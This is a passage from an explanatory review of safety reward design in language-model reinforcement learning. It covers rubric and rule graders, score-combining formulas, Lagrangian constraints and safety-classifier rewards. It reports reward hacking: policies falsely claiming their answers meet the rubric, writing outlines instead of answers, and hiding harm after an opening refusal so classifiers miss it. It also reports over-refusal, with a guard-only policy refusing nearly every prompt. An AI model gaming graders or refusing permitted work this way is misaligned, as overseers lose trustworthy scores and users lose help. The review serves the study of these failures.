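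Rules can also be combined with human labels. When the researchers added the rules to the reward model trained on human labels, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points, but the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.7 to 3.8 per cent.

The method depends on a capable grader. Mu and colleagues tried four graders, which judged propositions correctly 43.78, 68.05, 74.84 and 93.63 per cent of the time, from smallest to largest. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on a balanced set. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, may be less accurate on new answers because the researchers tuned its instructions on the same 518 completions they used to test it.

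Policies trained with weaker graders stayed about as safe but refused more safe prompts. The fitted rewards show the same pattern. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 5 per cent of comparisons for prompts that the model should firmly refuse and 33 per cent for prompts that it should answer. With the largest grader, both rates were below 2 per cent.

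Other differences between the two approaches are harder to adjust for. Researchers who knew the policy well labelled the completions for the rules, while a separate group of annotators provided the human ratings. People decided which response type each prompt required in the human-labelled run, and an automated system did so in the rule-based run. For prompts that the system marked as safe to answer, people agreed 85 per cent of the time. The final evaluators also came from the team that had developed the rules. Hiding the models' names guards against favouritism, but the evaluators may still have shared the team's view of what a good answer looks like.

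The comparison also covers only behaviour that people can spell out. Mu and colleagues warn that rules would be harder to specify for subjective tasks such as writing a high-quality essay. Rules applied to one answer at a time don't detect harms that show only across many answers. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but on one test of gender bias its preference for stereotyped readings rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 is always stereotyped.

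### Using rules to label preferences

Rules can also replace human annotators in training a reward model, as written principles did in *Constitutional AI*. Mu and colleagues avoided this approach because the reward model may not learn the rules faithfully. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses rules this way.

The researchers generated 400 safety rules with GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Applying all 100 to every pair of answers would take a lot of computation, and many rules would be irrelevant to a given pair. For example, a rule about sexual harassment doesn't help judge advice about a workplace fire. The researchers therefore trained a small model to pick five rules for each pair, favouring those that were relevant to the prompt and that best separated the two answers. A 70-billion-parameter model then rated both answers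 against the five rules, and the answer with the higher average rating was labelled as preferred.

To compare rule-based labels with human ones, Li and colleagues relabelled pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the original ones, then tested both on the safety part of RewardBench. Each figure is the percentage of items on which the reward model scored the correct answer higher, averaged over two runs.

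| Pairs | Labels | Questions a model should not answer | Safe prompts that look dangerous | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rules | 85.7 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| 1,000 | Human | 76.1 | 95.8 | 92.4 |
| 5,000 | Rules | 90.1 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| 5,000 | Human | 72.8 | 94.0 | 91.2 |

Rule labels gave the higher overall score, but they made the reward model more likely to prefer refusing safe requests. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, human labels had led to more needless refusals. Whether a reward model errs towards refusal thus seems to depend on the particular rules, labels and grader, not on whether a person or a model did the labelling.

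The overall score also favours caution, because refusing is correct on 490 of the 740 test items. If prompts to refuse and prompts to answer counted equally, the lead for rule labels at 5,000 pairs would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.8, and at 1,000 pairs rule labels and human labels would score almost the same.

Another comparison, on synthetic pairs, suggests that breaking a judgement into rules doesn't by itself improve a reward model. Reward models trained with five random rules per pair scored 93.3 overall, and one trained on GPT-4's direct preferences, without rules, scored 93.4. Selecting the rules carefully raised the overall score to 95.1, but the score on safe prompts fell again, from about 96 to 93.2. Li and colleagues also used their reward model to train two small policies, whose scores on a separate safety test rose by 2.6 and 0.7 points. They didn't train matching policies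 on a reward model with human labels, so their results don't show which kind of label produces the better policy.

### Claiming to satisfy the rubric

Later work has used separate criteria for each training task. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to write them for agents that use software tools. The criteria covered the choice of tools, the information passed to them, and the safety and helpfulness of the final response. Programs checked every criterion except whether the agent had refused, which a language model judged. Across four safety tests, training with these criteria reduced an 8-billion-parameter agent's average risk score from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent for a simpler rule-based reward and 26.0 per cent for a guard model. The advantage was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter agent, which scored 24.8 per cent with the detailed criteria,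 26.4 with the simpler rules and 27.7 with the guard model. The experiment did not test a reward based on human-labelled preferences, so it supports detailed rules over simpler ones but does not show that they beat preferences.

Loye and colleagues also subtracted 0.6 from the reward whenever the final response contained no reasoning, because a policy might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. When a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, a policy can also take the shortcut of stating that the answer does.

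*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a baseline policy trained on science questions often claimed that its answers were correct or met the grading criteria. A language model judged each answer against a list of weighted criteria, returning only true or false for each one. The policy had first learned to copy complete answers from a larger model, which had seen the criteria and been told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged such claims in 75.2 per cent of the policy's answers.

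One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The policy's output described a derivation and included claims that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's output that contained actual formulas.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The baseline's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, and nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions rather than from checking the quotations. The original scores had also become less useful for training, because all eight answers had full marks for 41.2 per cent of prompts, and GRPO could learn nothing from the rubric scores on those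 prompts.

The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, where the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. For a question about solid-state drives, it wrote directions such as "Provide a quantitative example" without providing one, and the judge again gave full marks.

A different first stage largely prevented the gaming. The policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word, instead of copying finished answers. After the same reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged 1.7 per cent of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that copying had taught the baseline to make such claims and that reinforcement learning then rewarded them. The judge had the same weakness in both cases, so a policy's earlier training can affect whether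 it learns to exploit a flaw in the judge.

These experiments did not involve safety training, and many safety rules leave less room for this trick. An answer that says "I can't help with that" and stops has refused, and one that urges the user to see a doctor has encouraged professional help. In both cases, the statement is the behaviour that the rule describes. But an answer can falsely claim to have met a safe request completely and accurately. Of the 21 propositions in OpenAI's study, the largest grader was also least accurate, at 83 per cent, on the proposition that an answer does this.

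## How is the safety score combined with a score for helpfulness?

Training on a safety score alone can't produce a useful policy, even if the score is perfectly accurate, because a flat refusal would get the highest score on every prompt. Developers therefore combine it with a helpfulness score. The formula they choose can change which answer gets the highest combined reward, even when each answer's two scores stay the same.

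OpenAI's rule-based rewards method adds the safety score to the helpfulness score. Other developers multiply the two scores, switch from one to the other, or maximise helpfulness while limiting harm. The table applies each method to three invented answers to the same risky request. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the example assumes that the safety scorer detects most, but not all, of the danger in the harmful instructions.

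| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product | Gate, prompt flagged | Gate, prompt not flagged | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Safe advice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

With a gate, the reward is the safety score alone if the system has flagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score is below a threshold, here 0.2. Otherwise the reward is the helpfulness score alone. In the constraint column, the reward is the helpfulness score minus 1.3 times the difference between 1 and the safety score. Each of the three answers ranks first in at least one column.

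### Adding or multiplying

Adding the two scores trades safety for helpfulness at a fixed rate. In the table, the two scores have equal weight, so the harmful instructions rank first. Doubling the weight on safety puts the flat refusal first, with 2.1 points against 2.0 for the advice. The advice ranks first only when the safety weight is between about 1.1 and 1.5, and a different prompt could need a different range.

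When the reward is the product of the two scores, an answer with half the safety score needs twice the helpfulness score to get the same reward. Helpfulness can't exceed 1, so an answer's reward can't exceed its safety score. The instructions therefore can't get a higher reward than the advice unless the scorer rates their safety above 0.32.

OpenAI multiplied the two scores when training GPT-5. Earlier safety training had taught its models to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when a request for the same details was reworded to sound more suspicious.

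Their alternative, called safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the user's intent. For each answer, the reward is

r = h · s

where s measures how well the answer follows OpenAI's written safety policy. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h can be high for either of two reasons. The answer may do what the user asked, or it may help indirectly by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives. When a full answer would break the policy, indirect help is the policy's remaining route to a high reward.

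Counting indirect help also deals with a problem with multiplying the two scores. If a flat refusal scored 0 for helpfulness, it would earn the same reward as the most dangerous answer, so training would not favour the refusal. A refusal that offers an alternative scores above 0 for helpfulness, so it earns a higher reward than the most dangerous answer.

Multiplying the two scores also requires that neither can be negative. A learned reward model can produce negative numbers, and an answer with a helpfulness score of −2 and a safety score of 0.1 would get −0.2. A fully safe answer, with a safety score of 1 and the same helpfulness score, would get −2, so the formula would favour the unsafe answer.

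Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with safe-completions and one with refusal training, and kept the architecture and the rest of the training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

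That scale scores a flat refusal 1 and safety education 2, so it rewards some of the same indirect help as the training did. A human evaluation is a more independent check, because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent.

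The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the smaller controlled pair showed a similar difference on general safety prompts.

None of these experiments compares multiplying the two scores with adding them. The safe-completion version also had different initial fine-tuning, which taught it to choose between answering directly, giving limited high-level guidance and refusing with a suggestion. The results therefore support the method as a whole, and the multiplication may account for only part of the gain.

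### Switching between scores

For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used a gate to choose between their scores. During reinforcement learning, the reward came from the safety model if the prompt was flagged for safety or the answer's safety score was low, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. Each reward model also learned from some of the other's data, and helpfulness comparisons made up about 10 per cent of the safety model's training mix.

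The threshold can determine which response ranks first when a risky prompt has no flag. In the constructed example, the harmful instructions have a safety score of 0.25, just above the threshold of 0.2, so their reward is their helpfulness score of 1.0. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would reduce their reward to their safety score of 0.25 and put the safe advice first. The harmful instructions would still rank above the flat refusal, whose reward is its helpfulness score of 0.1.

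A simpler gate depends only on the prompt. For example, in the study that used the Jev classifier, the reward penalised harmful responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used a similar split to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason before answering.

Their early runs used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became shorter, and the policy began refusing harmless requests too. Kim and colleagues point out that an irrelevant reply can satisfy such a reward. For example, a policy could answer a question about making a Molotov cocktail with "Cocktails are sweet" and still count as safe.

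They then added harmless prompts, including some that only looked dangerous. On harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation model, which scores an answer for several kinds of harm. The reward was 1 if the highest of these scores was below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. On harmless prompts, the reward came from a general preference model, rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer with the wrong format received a reward of 0 on either kind of prompt.

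This scheme applies only one of the two scores to each answer, so the mix of prompts determines their relative weight. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 per cent and found that larger shares produced policies that were safer but refused more.

They recommend separate rewards over a single preference reward for all prompts, but their comparison supports this only modestly. When they scored harmful prompts with the preference model instead, the resulting policies lay on nearly the same trade-off curve between safety and refusal. Separate rewards covered a wider stretch of that curve, so developers can choose a safer policy if they accept more refusals.

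Some rewards combine several of these formulas. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that can look up written safety rules before answering. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On harmless prompts that look sensitive, a safe answer earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0. The final reward is this total multiplied by factors that penalise invented look-ups and broken formatting.

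By that arithmetic, an answer to a sensitive prompt that complies but contains something unsafe earns 1.0, twice as much as a safe refusal. Reinforcement learning still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average safety from 96.0 to 98.9 per cent and cut its over-refusal from 16.3 to 6.0 per cent. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard both supplied the rewards and judged these tests, so the results may make the trained model look better than it is.

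A small term can have a large effect, as one of their experiments shows. The policy was consulting the rules too often, so the researchers subtracted 0.1 whenever it used them in responding to a sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 steps, it stopped using them on those prompts altogether.

GRPO's rescaling is a likely explanation. When every answer to a prompt is safe and compliant, the main reward terms are equal and GRPO magnifies the 0.1-point difference, as it can magnify small differences in length under a phrase-matching reward.

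### Penalising refusals

Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard and used it to compare a safety reward with and without other terms. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and flags refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first.

The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward used a second model, WorldPM, to give a helpfulness score H:

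- r = min(−10, H) if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe
- r = min(−5, H) if the answer was a refusal
- r = H in all other cases

A refusal could therefore earn at most −5, however dangerous the request, and an unsafe response at most −10. All the training prompts came from the harmful parts of WildJailbreak, a public collection, so the hybrid reward discouraged refusal on the prompts where other methods encourage it. To score well, the policy had to give a safe answer that Qwen3Guard didn't count as a refusal.

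The Qwen team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts from the same collection. To avoid using the reward's own judge, they measured safety with Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, and WildGuard, another safety classifier. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. All figures are percentages, and the chat column is a win rate judged by GPT-4.1.

| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Chat | Maths | Code | Science |
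|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct: hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning: before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
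| Reasoning: hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything, 96.6 per cent of prompts. The refusal rate isn't split between harmful and benign prompts, but if it covers the whole test set of 2,210, the policy must have refused at least 64 per cent of the benign ones, even if it refused every harmful one.

The same policy kept most of its ability in maths, code and science, and its chat score fell only slightly. The questions used to test these abilities are very different from the harmful prompts it trained on, so ordinary capability tests would have revealed little of its over-refusal.

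The hybrid reward brought refusals below their starting level in both modes, and chat scores rose. Science scores fell, by 4.7 points in reasoning mode. WildGuard rated about one in 50 direct answers as not safe, while Qwen3-235B rated more than one in eight as not safe. Their ratings had agreed closely for the guard-only policy, perhaps because a refusal is easier to judge than a partial answer to a harmful request. Without human labels, it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

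The hybrid reward added the helpfulness score and the limit on refusals at the same time, so finding out which prevented the collapse into refusal would require a run with only one of them.

### Limiting the average harm

A constraint lets developers state how much harm they will accept instead of choosing a weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harmfulness. The policy should then maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit d. Training turns this into a single objective,

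average of r − λ · (c − d)

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. *BeaverTails* (2023), which applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca-7B, describes updating λ alongside the policy.

At any one moment, the constraint is therefore a weighted sum, and training adjusts the weight. In the constructed example, limiting the average cost to 0.2 makes the safe advice the best choice, as does any multiplier between about 1.1 and 1.5. A developer using a sum would have to find a weight in this same narrow range by hand.

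But the limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still give some very harmful answers. If the limit is raised to 0.3, the best policy gives safe advice 82 per cent of the time and harmful instructions 18 per cent of the time. Its average cost is exactly 0.3, which meets the constraint. Very safe answers to some prompts can also offset dangerous answers to others.

*Safe RLHF* repeated the process for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B and producing models called Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Human labellers judged 53.1 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.5 per cent of Beaver-v3's. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Beaver-v3 scored 245 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 268 above it for harmlessness, equivalent to win rates of about 80 and 82 per cent. Alpaca-7B was a very unsafe starting point, so these gains alone don't show how a constraint compares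 with a well-chosen fixed weight.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that adjusting λ makes training unstable. They replace it with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

average of r − λ · max(average of c − d, 0)

They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a λ of 100 is enough. They assume that the average reward can't be negative. If it could be as low as −R_max, λ would have to be twice as large for the same argument to work.

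Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment. When they fixed it at 30, their cost model rated every answer safe, but many answers lost much of their helpfulness. When they let it vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. The fixed penalty still applies to an average. In the constructed example with a limit of 0.3, a large enough λ produces the same mixture, which gives harmful instructions 18 per cent of the time.

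Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model from *Safe RLHF*, which learns from comparisons as well as safe or unsafe labels. A positive cost means unsafe. Comparing two safe answers pushes up the cost of the less safe one. They construct a case with about five answers in which this effect outweighs the labels and gives a safe answer a positive cost. However, that answer is compared only with a safer one, and in real data, comparisons with more harmful answers would push its cost back down.

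Pandit and colleagues replace the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the classifier rated 106 of their policy's answers safe, compared with 22 for the *Safe RLHF* policy, but it had also supplied the cost during their policy's training. Human judges saw a smaller difference between the two policies. Across 1,172 prompts, the new policy had a win rate of 59 per cent for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the effects of the new cost model and the fixed penalty to future work.

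*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two variants that change what the limit applies to. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe instead of relying on an estimated average, and RAD compares whole distributions of cost. Comparing distributions could reveal a few very harmful answers that an average would mask if most answers were safe.

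### When the safety score is wrong

All these formulas depend on the safety score, and adding helpfulness can make errors in that score more harmful. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives a set of harmful instructions 0.95 for safety instead of 0.25, while the other scores in the first table stay the same. The instructions then get a combined score of 1.95 under the sum, 0.95 under the product and 0.94 under the constraint, which is higher than either of the other answers in every case. Under the gate, they get 1.0 if the prompt has no flag, which is again the highest score.

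If the prompt does have a flag, the reward is the safety score alone, and the flat refusal still scores highest, by 0.05. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training on that reward would make the missed instructions slightly less common relative to the refusal. Training on the product would multiply their odds relative to the safe advice by about 540. A safety-only reward does little to push the policy toward harm that the scorer misses, whereas a product gives the highest reward to the missed answers that are most useful to an attacker.

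The Qwen3Guard results are consistent with this. Qwen3-235B rated 0.3 per cent of the guard-only policy's direct answers as not safe, but 13.5 per cent of the hybrid policy's. The limit on refusals could also explain the gap, because it pushed the hybrid policy to answer harmful prompts in some form.

False alarms have the opposite effect, favouring refusals. If the scorer gives the safe advice only 0.2 for safety, the product of its two scores falls to 0.08, just below the flat refusal's 0.10. With a sum, the advice would score 0.6 and the refusal 1.10. Repeated errors like this on one topic could teach the policy to refuse everything related to that topic.

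Multiplying the two scores can also push the policy towards the limit of what the rules allow, even if the scorer is accurate. Suppose extra detail raises an answer's helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers its safety from 1.0 to 0.9. The reward rises from 0.50 to 0.54, so training favours the more detailed answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a safety score of 0.9 represents, which the people who set the scale have to decide.

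Gates that depend on the prompt add another source of error. If the system labels a dual-use request harmless, a prompt-only gate doesn't penalise the policy for giving dangerous details. If it labels a harmless request harmful, a flat refusal receives the maximum score. An accurate safety scorer can't correct either mistake, because the gate determines which score is used.

With an adjustable constraint, false alarms can affect every prompt at once. The original cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from the *Safe RLHF* policy as safe, although Pandit and colleagues report that human reviewers found at least 714 of them safe. If such errors hold the measured average cost above the limit, λ keeps rising until helpfulness hardly affects the reward.

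## Where does the remaining harm go when a safety classifier is the reward?

A classifier that wrongly passes a harmful answer gives it almost the same reward as a good refusal. Training may therefore remove only the harm the classifier detects, or replace it with harm the classifier misses. Suppose 10 per cent of a policy's answers to harmful prompts are harmful and the classifier misses a fifth of them. If training removes only the harmful answers it detects, about 2 per cent of answers are still harmful. If the policy also learns to write more of the kind it misses, 5 per cent might be harmful. Total harm falls in both cases, so an average safety score improves even though undetected harm has more than doubled in the second.

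Lee and colleagues designed their study of the classifier Jev to tell these outcomes apart. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and ran each main setting twice with different random seeds.

### Share and amount

Jev gives each answer a probability p of being harmful. Lee and colleagues define Jev's confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, and call a judgement confident if its confidence is at least 0.93. Jev confidently passes an answer with p = 0.03. It is uncertain about an answer with p = 0.4, which a developer could send to a stronger and more expensive judge. A confident miss is a harmful answer that Jev confidently passes, so it never reaches the stronger judge.

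Two measures track these misses during training:

share = confident misses / harmful answers

amount = confident misses / all answers to harmful prompts

The amount of undetected harm is the overall rate of harm multiplied by the share that goes undetected, so the amount and the share can move in opposite directions. In the main Llama run, the rate of harm fell from 10.3 to 3.0 per cent while the share rose from 14.3 to 18.1 per cent, so the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent. Lee and colleagues call this pattern "concentration". They use "escape" only for a statistically significant rise in the amount.

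Jev's own scores can't show how many harmful answers it misses, so two reference judges decided which answers were harmful. Qwen3Guard scored every answer in each run, and the researchers counted only its "unsafe" label as harm, not "controversial". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored every answer to a harmful prompt. Neither judge's scores were part of the reward. The researchers compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

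### A protocol for checking a classifier

Lee and colleagues propose four stages of checks for any classifier that returns probabilities. Before training, the team fixes the wording of the questions and chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95 per cent of confident judgements match human labels. With 100 labelled answers, this rule gave a threshold of 0.93.

The team then tested the classifier, Jev, on more human-labelled answers to see which way it errs. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2 per cent) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 would have cut the confident misses to 1.9 per cent, but it would also have increased the share of all answers counted as uncertain from 19 to 63 per cent. When the researchers appended an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of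 safety to 801 harmful answers, at most 1.7 per cent of Jev's verdicts changed, and none of the confident ones did.

In the next stage, the team trains a policy on the classifier's scores and measures the amount of passed harm. If it falls significantly, the reward passes the test, even if the share has risen. If it rises significantly, the team should choose another classifier or another form of reward. If the change could be due to chance, the team moves to the last stage, a human audit, in which people read a sample of answers from late in training. A significant rise according to the other reference judge also leads to this audit.

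A new version of the classifier requires new offline tests, a check that the old threshold still works, and new training runs. Jev's vendor released an update that agreed with the old version on 98 to 99 per cent of test answers and had 29 confident misses instead of 30. The original rule for choosing the threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two calibration answers, so the researchers kept 0.93.

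Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance. They derived the other criteria from this study's results, so the study illustrates the protocol but can't be an independent test of it.

### Probability against a yes-or-no verdict

The table shows how Qwen3Guard's measurements for the Llama policy changed between the first 50 steps and steps 150–299. The binary reward converts Jev's probability to 0 or 1. The runs in the last two rows added a helpfulness score on harmless prompts.

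| Reward and seed | Harmful answers (%) | Share confidently passed (%) | Amount confidently passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 42 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, seed 43 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Binary, seed 42 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Binary, seed 43 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |
| Probability and helpfulness, seed 42 | 7.7 → 3.0 | 16.1 → 15.2 | 1.25 → 0.47 |
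| Probability and helpfulness, seed 43 | 13.2 → 1.7 | 10.9 → 27.8 | 1.43 → 0.47 |

Across both policies, 11 runs used Jev's probability as the reward, some with a stronger KL penalty or a higher learning rate. The amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 according to Qwen3Guard, significantly in seven, and in ten according to gpt-oss. In most runs, however, missed harm made up a larger share of the harm that remained. Training on the probability thus reduced both the harm that Jev detected and the harm that it missed, but the missed harm usually fell more slowly.

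Under the binary reward, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and both increases were significant. A developer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed this, because the share of harmful requests that the policy carried out on *HarmBench* still fell from 28.7 per cent to 16.3 and 16.7 per cent.

Much of the rise came from medical and mental-health prompts, where the amount went up by 5.2 and 6.7 points. On the other prompts it went up by only 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. However, the researchers made this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss detected no significant change on the health prompts.

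### Why the form of the reward matters

A binary reward creates ties, because an answer with a 1 per cent probability of harm scores the same as one with 40 per cent.

Suppose that 80 per cent of a policy's responses to a prompt are harmful and detected by the classifier, 10 per cent are harmful but missed, and 10 per cent are refusals. Training on a binary reward removes the detected harm and increases the other two equally, to 50 per cent each. Missed harm becomes five times as common, even though the reward scores it the same as a refusal.

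Now suppose Jev gives the refusal a 1 per cent probability of harm and the missed answer 5 per cent. Both judgements are confident, but the probability reward is 0.99 for the refusal and 0.95 for the missed answer. GRPO magnifies this small gap. In a group of seven such refusals and one missed answer, the missed answer gets an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes the policy away from it. Under the binary reward, all eight answers score 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

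This mechanism could explain why missed harm fell under one reward and rose under the other, though Lee and colleagues did not test it directly. The mechanism depends on the classifier rating missed harm at least slightly worse than a refusal. If the classifier rates missed harm slightly better, GRPO magnifies that error too.

The researchers did count how often groups gave no signal. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92 per cent of harmful-prompt groups under the binary reward, compared with 70 to 75 per cent under the probability. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both outcomes as

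1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

where q is the chance that an answer scores 1. If Jev had rejected one answer in ten on every prompt, 57 per cent of groups of eight would have been mixed. Only 8 per cent were, so rejected answers must have been rarer than that or bunched together on a few prompts.

The problem also occurs in mathematics. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a training run in which 69 per cent of groups gave no signal. Those groups had only four answers each, which makes ties more likely, so 92 per cent in groups of eight is high. Even the probability reward left most Llama groups tied, possibly because near-identical refusals would tend to get identical scores. About 40 per cent of Qwen groups tied under that reward.

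Lee and colleagues also point out that rewards in the remaining groups varied much more under the binary reward, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 early in training compared with 0.06. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the larger spread should not by itself produce larger updates. But the policy then learns about harmful prompts from about one group in twelve.

The evidence that the reward's form matters comes mainly from two Llama runs, because the researchers did not try the binary version of Jev on Qwen. They did train both policies on yes-or-no verdicts from another model, GPT-4o-mini. In those runs, passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of the changes was significant. It is also unknown whether a reward with three or five levels would avoid the problem.

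### When a graded reward still fails

A classifier can be unsafe to train on even when the reward is its probability. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with the open classifier WildGuard in two Llama runs and again used its probabilities as the reward. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the overall rate of harm fell to about half a per cent and passed harm hardly changed. Measured with gpt-oss, passed harm rose in both runs, and the rise in one of them, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent, was significant.

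Most of the answers behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for, like the disguised harm in the constructed phrase-matching example. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. The *HarmBench* attack rate fell to 4.0 and 6.3 per cent, but the average StrongREJECT score, which also measures harm, rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. Nobody checked these answers by hand, so it is unclear which judge was right, but a team relying on Qwen3Guard alone would have seen no warning.

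Graded rewards failed more severely in mathematics. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, without a KL penalty. The reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that a proposed solution was right, given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

The judges came to accept many more wrong answers. With the most accurate judge, the share of the smaller policy's wrong answers that were accepted rose from 16 to 47 per cent, while the policy's accuracy on new problems stayed at 33 per cent. With the judge it fooled most, the share rose from 43 to 99 per cent and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. One accepted solution correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, more accurate judges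 tended to end up accepting fewer wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.69 between a judge's accuracy and how far it was fooled.

The contrast with Jev probably arises because any policy can earn a high safety reward by refusing, whereas a small model often can't solve the maths problem. When Wang rewarded the smaller policy directly for correct answers, its accuracy still did not detectably improve. A policy that can't improve at the task can only raise its score by being more convincing. If this explanation is right, safety rewards that discourage refusals might produce results more like those in mathematics, because refusing would no longer be an easy way to score well.

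### What human readers found

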